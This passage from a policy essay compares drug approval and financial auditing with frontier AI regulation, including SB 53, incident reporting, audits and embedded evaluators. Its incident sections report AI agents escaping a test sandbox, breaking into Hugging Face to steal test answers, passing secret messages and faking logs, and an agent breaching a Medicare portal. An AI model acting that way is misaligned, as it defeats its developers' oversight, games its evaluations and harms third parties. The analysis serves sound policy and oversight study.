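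The people who adulterated the heparin knew what they had done, so an investigator with access to them might have exposed the adulteration without chemical tests. American officials had no such access, so they needed a laboratory to find out what was in the vials. The case also shows the risk of relying on fixed tests, because the substitute resembled heparin in just the ways that the standard tests measured, whether by design or by luck. An AI developer that knows which tests a regulator will use could similarly train a model to pass them.

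### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. In 2024 they doubted that frontier AI met these conditions, but said it might later. By late 2026, frontier AI comes closer to meeting some of them than others.

The condition that frontier AI meets best is that its companies are identifiable. The developers of the largest models are few and well known. Large companies can also afford compliance departments, which produce much of the information that regulators rely on. Identifying companies would be harder if the law also covered the many businesses that adapt other companies' models.

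Identifying the product is harder for AI than for drugs. Pellworth's pill contains the same molecule whoever takes it, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients. An AI model's risks can change with every update, round of further training or added tool. Drug law can require a new application when a product changes, and Baxter had to file one just to switch suppliers. An AI regulator could require the same for major updates once it had decided which updates counted as major, but it would rarely see how customers had changed their own copies.

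Drug development is hard to hide, because a company needs volunteers, hospitals and eventually buyers. Frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest the companies supplying the computing could notice a large training run. But nobody has to report such a run to a federal licensing agency, and a developer could move to a country with laxer rules. A drug that fails its trials usually does no harm once it is shelved, but thieves can copy an unreleased model, which is one reason Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing development as well as release.

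AI testing is much less visible than drug testing. Pellworth can't run a large trial in secret, since doctors, hospitals and outside statisticians all take part. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers, run the test ten times and report only the best result. The access that the federal government gained in June 2026 depends on the developer's consent, so it does little to prevent this.

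Drug and AI testing differ most in the risks they can measure. Toxicologists have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know which signs to look for in the blood, how often the damage occurs and what happens to patients who suffer it. AI testers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Sample size was an obstacle for Pellworth, but AI testers can put a million questions to a model. Their difficulty is that those questions are not a random sample of what an ingenious attacker will try.

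Carpenter and Ezell compare such testing to the stress tests that regulators apply to financial companies, which also depend on someone imagining the right scenario. Tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testing has improved since 2024, but it still gives officials much weaker grounds for a decision than a large drug trial.

### Applications or base models

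The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style approval suits AI applications better than the general-purpose base models they are built on. An application that reads X-rays has a stated purpose, so a regulator can check whether it works and how often it goes wrong. A base model has no fixed list of uses, and its developer seldom makes specific, testable claims about its benefits. Officials would have trouble weighing the model's benefits against its risks because they couldn't measure either one.

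For base models, the institute would require at least thorough documentation. It also suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system. American policy may be moving that way. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator for frontier AI like FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American stockbrokers.

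By contrast, *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends an approval gate for the base model, since a flaw there can spread to every product built on it, and a second gate for high-risk applications. The institute accepts that defining the first gate would take a great deal of work, that drug-style tests may miss unexpected abilities, and that the cost could favour large companies.

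Whether it is better to license applications or base models depends on the danger. If the worry is a faulty medical tool, the application is the right thing to license. But somebody who wants help with a biological weapon will go straight to the base model instead of looking for an approved application. Proposals for frontier licences were mainly meant to address that danger. The AI Now Institute is right that base models are harder to test, but licensing only applications would do little to prevent this kind of misuse.

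### How far the comparison supports the institutional argument

Institutions do most of the daily work of drug regulation, as defenders of AI licensing say. But FDA officials, who spend much of their time reading, mostly read records of measurements, such as blood tests, blood-pressure readings and checks on factory samples. When the standard tests could not distinguish heparin from its substitute, an honest record of a passed test gave no protection.

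A government can introduce licensing before good tests exist. The 1906 drug law let federal officials act against a medicine only once it was on sale. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, it required proof of effectiveness as well. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the AI Now Institute's project, argues that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Carpenter and Ezell agree that the FDA influenced how companies test drugs, but stress how much the agency relied on advances in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research that it did not control.

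An AI licence could likewise come before reliable tests and give developers a reason to pay for better ones. Until those tests existed, officials would have to choose between refusing models that may be harmless and approving models on evidence they knew was weak. Drug regulators had decades to improve, and often improved only after a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst harms from AI could be hard to recover from, which would make learning from disasters far more dangerous.

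## Documents and incident reports required of AI developers

Laws in California, New York and the EU require the largest AI developers to document how they control severe risks and to report certain incidents. The FDA can refuse a drug if the company's documentation is poor, but none of these laws requires an official to approve an AI model before its release. California's law, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026, so there is now almost a year of evidence about it.

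### How a document becomes enforceable

Fennimore, the invented developer from earlier, released a model without running its test of whether the model could help someone build biological weapons. If Fennimore had never published a safety framework, a prosecutor might have to persuade a court that the release was unsafe. Experts would disagree about what the model could do and how much testing a careful company would have done.

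Now suppose the law required Fennimore to publish a framework and follow it. In the framework, Fennimore promises that staff will run the test before every release and that the head of safety will sign the result. The prosecutor needs the framework, the release date and proof that nobody signed a result before that date. The court can decide the case without judging whether the model is dangerous. If Fennimore also announced that it had followed its framework, the announcement is a second offence.

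Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, failing to publish or file a required document, or failing to report an incident. A false statement is excused if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. That defence does not cover breaking the framework, so Fennimore would still be in breach if its managers honestly but wrongly believed that someone had run the test.

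The framework also helps investigators, who know from it that a signed test result should exist and whom to question if it doesn't. SB 53 helps them less than it could, because it has no general requirement to keep test results. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must then keep the full text for five years.

### The duties in three laws

In California, a developer's framework must describe its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights. When it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment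 of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The law defines catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk, but adds a form of registration. Before developing or operating a frontier model, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a privately held company to list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.

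The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Developers who sign it agree to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model.

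| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | The same | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates |
| What they publish or file | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal risk | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Notification and technical documentation; under the code, a framework and model reports |
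| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
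| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |

Illinois's law uses California's definition of a reportable incident and also requires developers to undergo audits. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging around safety frameworks. The paper lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

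California's fines apply only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalties section does not cover them.

The law also requires the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to review developers' incident reports, but it gives nobody in the state government a stated duty to read the frameworks. Developers submit the reports through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the public will get only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

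Summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models may be shared even less widely. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that permission does not mention the summaries, and the emergency office must restrict access to them. New York's department can share both. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Developers often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so the summaries could be among the most useful documents a state receives.

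### The first complaints

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with that rating, in case a model deceived its developers or hid its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

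OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when a high cybersecurity rating coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it issued with GPT-5.3-Codex. Based on its tests and the judgment of its own experts, it had concluded that the model lacked such autonomy. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks unaided.

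A court could settle what the framework meant by reading it. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the court would then have to establish only whether OpenAI applied the safeguards, which it could do by questioning staff and checking records. If OpenAI's reading is right, the court would have to decide how autonomous the model was, which is the measurement problem that a documentation duty is supposed to avoid.

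The Midas Project's next complaint needed less technical measurement. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new law, promising to rate each new model from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no such ratings in the safety reports for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra.

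OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. The Midas Project answered that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. Anyone can check whether the ratings are in the published reports. If they aren't, OpenAI might still have made them privately, and an investigator could find out by demanding the files. The question would then be whether OpenAI had published the summaries that SB 53 requires.

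No fine under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December 2026. In February, the attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. In late September, it subpoenaed OpenAI over a separate incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Both complaints came from an outside group that read what OpenAI had published. That method works when outsiders can see whether a developer kept its promise, but it would not reveal that Fennimore had skipped a test and lied about it. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs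 the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### A break-in that nobody had to report

The subpoena concerned an incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the usual safeguards and confined the models to a computing environment without internet access. The AI agents found an unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

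Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI voluntarily announced its part five days later. On 10 August a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) explains why a developer might not have to report an incident. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm: stolen or altered weights that lead to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must use deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test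 designed to provoke that behaviour, and the episode must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguable and the last was the hardest to meet. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. At the end of August, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This finding makes deception easier to argue, but it came more than two weeks after the state official had spoken. Arnold and Llerena object that an incident report is meant to produce the facts, yet under the law a company may need most of those facts to know whether it must report.

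A report would not have had to contain much, since the state's form asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena also want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded, so their report did not settle the matter.

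### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government had learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

California's 15-day reporting deadline would not necessarily prevent a three-month delay, because it starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that didn't find the breach in its logs until September could still report it on time, and SB 53 does not set a standard for how closely a developer must monitor its agents.

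After noticing a breach, the company has to decide whether it is reportable. Without a death, injury or catastrophe, a breach like Medicare's could qualify in California only as a case of deception, and only if it met all the conditions that Arnold and Llerena describe. The EU code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. It gives signatories five days to report them, but that period also starts only when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. An ordinary Californian report would go to an office in California, which would have no obligation to tell the Australian government.

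A reporting duty is most useful against a company that notices an incident, recognises that it must be reported and keeps quiet. Messages and logs could then be evidence of who knew and when. To cover incidents that the company misses, the law would also have to require monitoring. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked in August for developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. OpenAI had lobbied against California's SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the expense could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that such safeguards might still be necessary.

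This monitoring is technical detection carried out by the company rather than the state. It can fail even when the company is honest, because the agents it monitors can tamper with the record, as happened with the faked logs.

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control, even when nobody is hurt, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. To keep this manageable, developers could include most incidents in periodic reports, but for urgent ones they would have to send a brief notice first and details later. Agencies would have the power to investigate and to revise the list of reportable events. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a company must report what its risk assessments find, but the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them. This recalls Coglianese and Lazer's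 calculation.

### Promises too vague to break

Even a well-monitored company can write a framework that commits it to very little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for providing only "disclosure of intentions". A California State Assembly analysis acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could write that senior staff will consider appropriate safeguards if a model seems dangerous. That sentence would address one of the ten topics, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone had broken the commitment.

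The law may encourage developers to make vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break. OpenAI's promise of ratings from one to three gave the Midas Project something specific to look for. If OpenAI had promised only to "take account of" loss of control, there might have been no second complaint.

A company can also rewrite its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This wording seems to let a company weaken a safeguard, release a model under the weaker rule and tell the public a few weeks later. The Future of Life Institute warned that many developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments, KQED reported.

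The usual reply is that a legislature can set minimum contents for these documents, as the American rules for meat plants do. An AI law could require them to name a test for each listed danger, the score that prevents release, the person who decides and the records that staff must keep. Fennimore might then have to promise not to release a model that helped novices complete more than 20 per cent of the steps in a mock weapons task, and to have its head of safety sign the result.

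An investigator could use Fennimore's files to check the signature, the date and the score, but not whether 20 per cent is a safe limit. Meat plants can rely on laboratory work showing which cooking temperatures kill Salmonella, but AI developers have nothing comparable for weapons or loss of control. So requiring minimum contents would do more to stop companies being vague about their own conduct than to establish how dangerous their models are.

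Detailed rules may also go out of date. AEI argues that compulsory transparency should come first because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. New York's financial regulator can write detailed rules and revise them, which offers a compromise. California's emergency office has much less power, because SB 53 lets it make rules only to accept compliance with federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own.

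*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws while companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards. In the law's first year, legislators learned that their definition of an incident excluded a break-in by hundreds of AI agents, which supports that defence to some extent.

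The Carnegie study also describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, following a principle set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). That description is generous, because SB 53 lets the attorney general sue but doesn't provide for routine inspections or compulsory audits. The Carnegie study itself recommends that California build up independent assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

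A licence requirement would give officials another remedy for vague frameworks. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to prove that a company broke its framework, so unclear wording benefits the company. If the framework were part of a licence application, an official could withhold the licence until the company made the wording definite.

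## Audits and inspectors inside the company

Even if Fennimore's framework explicitly promises that the head of safety will sign a test result before every release, someone has to check that the signature is there. No California official is routinely required to do this, and the Midas Project could check only what OpenAI had published. Auditors, however, can see a company's files. Finance has relied on auditors for generations, and most proposals for AI audits borrow from it.

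### How an auditor tests a control

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of American public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. These controls are routines that prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that two managers must approve every large payment. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

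Suppose Fennimore sells shares to the public and paid 800 invoices for computing last year, each of which needed two approvals. The auditor picks one invoice and follows it from the original order through the cloud company's bill and the approvals to the entry in the accounts. This check, called a walkthrough, shows whether the control could catch a false invoice if everyone followed it. To learn whether staff followed it, the auditor draws a sample of perhaps 25 invoices, looks for both approvals on each and repeats some of the checks the managers should have made. Auditing standards don't let the auditor rely on the managers' statements alone.

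The auditor grades gaps in the controls by severity. The most severe is a material weakness, a gap that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error big enough to matter to investors. If the auditor finds even one, it must say publicly that the controls are ineffective, even if every figure in the accounts is correct.

Auditing a sample of records can reveal careless habits but is likely to miss one deliberate act, as the formula used earlier for side effects in drug trials shows. If Fennimore's staff skipped the second approval on 10 per cent of invoices, a sample of 25 has a 93 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If they skipped it on 1 per cent, the chance is 22 per cent. If a manager skipped it once, to hide a false payment, the chance is about 3 per cent.

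This matters less for some AI safety duties, because a developer releases only a few models a year and an auditor could examine the signed test result for each one. Access to the model weights is more like the invoices, since staff may open the files thousands of times.

### Who checks the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors check whether the evidence in the file of a finished audit justified the auditor's opinion. If the auditor signed without enough evidence, the inspectors record a "Part I.A deficiency", even if the accounts were correct.

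The latest reports on the six largest firms came out in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates:

| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| The four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
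| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The board chooses most audits for inspection because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Smaller firms tend to do worse. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 39 per cent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors faulted 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

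Nobody outside the process can be sure why the four biggest firms improved so much in 2025. Their deficiency rate fell to 8 per cent, while extending the earlier trend would have given 14 to 17 per cent. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000 and suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The post describes this explanation as speculation, because the law keeps firms' challenges to draft findings secret. The board's financial penalties also fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

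A deficiency rate therefore reflects the inspectors' strictness as well as the auditors' work. It can also reflect cheating. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, partly through former board employees, and used them to improve those audits' files beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Examiners who stay in the bank

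Banks have government examiners as well as outside auditors, and at the largest American banks some of the examiners work on site all year. In June 2012 the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told senators that his agency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. In the early 2020s the OCC employed more than 2,000 examiners, and the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the states had their own.

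An auditor mainly gives an opinion on last year's accounts. Bank examiners judge whether a bank is run safely, and can question a decision while managers are still making it. They have a legal right to the bank's records and can demand changes in private without first going to court. Banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) through fees, but no bank can dismiss its examiners.

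Inspectors who stay inside a company for a long time can become too deferential to it. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. His report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up.

Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Finding more problems would have done little to help the bank, since examiners already knew of so many.

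### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, joined the country's main share index in 2018. Wirecard said that where it had no licence, partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines handled the payments and owed it commission. This business supplied most of its reported profit. A trustee supposedly held the money for Wirecard in escrow accounts.

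EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade. The obvious way to check a bank balance is to ask the bank directly. According to the *Financial Times*, EY did not do this for the 2016 to 2018 accounts with the Singaporean bank that was supposed to hold up to €1 billion. Instead, it relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself.

The newspaper began publishing leaked documents about false accounting in Wirecard's Singapore office in January 2019. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded by banning bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. That October the newspaper published internal records of the Dubai partner's supposed customers. Several of the companies listed said they had never heard of the partner.

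Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired KPMG to do a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner business had earned its reported revenue, partly because the partners and the trustee had not co-operated. By then a new trustee claimed to hold the money at two banks in the Philippines. In June, the banks told EY directly that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. The missing €1.9 billion was about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020, a week after announcing that EY could not confirm the cash.

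As EY said, the fraud was elaborate and involved several parties around the world. But EY needed a reply from a bank to expose it, not a new forensic technique like the chemistry the FDA needed to find the contaminant in heparin. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies and similar clients.

### Who pays the auditor

Wirecard chose and paid its own auditor, EY, as nearly every company does. An auditor who asks awkward questions may lose the client, along with any other work it does for them. In 2000, Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Sarbanes-Oxley now forbids auditors from selling many of those services to the companies they audit and makes independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, but the company still pays the auditor.

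The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and technicians repeated some of their measurements.

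Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants also cut their pollution. The experiment changed payment, assignment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Independent pay might have had much less effect if nobody had measured the chimneys again.

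### Levels of assurance for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for bringing this kind of scrutiny to AI companies. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are among the contributors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company and not only its released models.

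They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

At level 1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The auditor might test Fennimore's model and read the company's account of its safeguards, but could say little about how the company makes decisions.

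At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. The auditor looks at the organisation as well as the model, and could read governance records, interview staff and examine how the company trains its models and allocates its computing. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

At level 3 the auditor takes still less on trust and covers the full range of relevant systems and processes. At level 4 the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the conclusions. That would require continuous verification that works even if the company tries to cheat. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and call for research to make both feasible.

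By this scale, the audits available now are weakest against a company that lies. A level 2 auditor might well catch Fennimore's managers signing for a test they had skipped, because the results would be missing and the auditor could ask the staff about them. But a clean report would not rule out that the managers had skipped the test, forged the results and coached the staff. Financial auditors face the same limit, as Wirecard showed, but they can write to a company's banks and customers to check its claims.

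AI systems also change faster than most company accounts, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with automated monitoring of the systems. To address concerns about auditors' pay and competence, they recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB.

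### The first legal duty to be audited

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. When the governor signed it in July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers must also publish a safety framework, which auditors can compare with the company's records.

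Other states are working on regulating auditors. California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. Its companion, SB 813, calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license AI auditors. Licensing auditors may be easier than licensing models, because a state can ask auditors about their training and conflicts of interest without deciding how dangerous a model is.

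There may not be enough competent auditors by 2028. Commenting on a proposed federal framework that would rely on private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that government-run assessment could be faster because there are only about five frontier laboratories. The comparison with banks supports this. Thousands of listed companies need accountants, but a few government teams could cover all the frontier laboratories, if the government could hire them.

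### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have controls that monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop the models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

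Sarbanes-Oxley uses much the same arrangement of controls, internal checks, outside auditor and independent directors, but the accord leaves out the parts that make the arrangement compulsory. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also said it was very hard for an outsider to get into models this complex, even though the plan calls for external audits.

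The accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB either. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but she has identified a real gap.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic has gone further than the accord by letting outsiders work inside the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) added that a team from METR, the nonprofit that helped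 investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had started work with similar access and would publish its risk assessments.

These evaluators resemble resident bank examiners in what they can see, but they have much less power. An examiner who thinks a bank is taking a dangerous risk can order it to stop, while an embedded evaluator can only object and perhaps publish. METR, for example, is at Anthropic by invitation. It has six people there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

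Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company is itself paying Accenture, though it says pooled or government money would be better.

More than 100 researchers and others published the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on the day of the Accenture announcement. The letter asks for evaluators who keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture has trouble meeting the last condition because in December 2025 it and Anthropic set up a joint business group to bring Anthropic's models to large companies, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture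 staff. Enron's auditor had a similar conflict. METR is better placed to meet the condition because it doesn't sell AI products.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed making such arrangements compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei opposes a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

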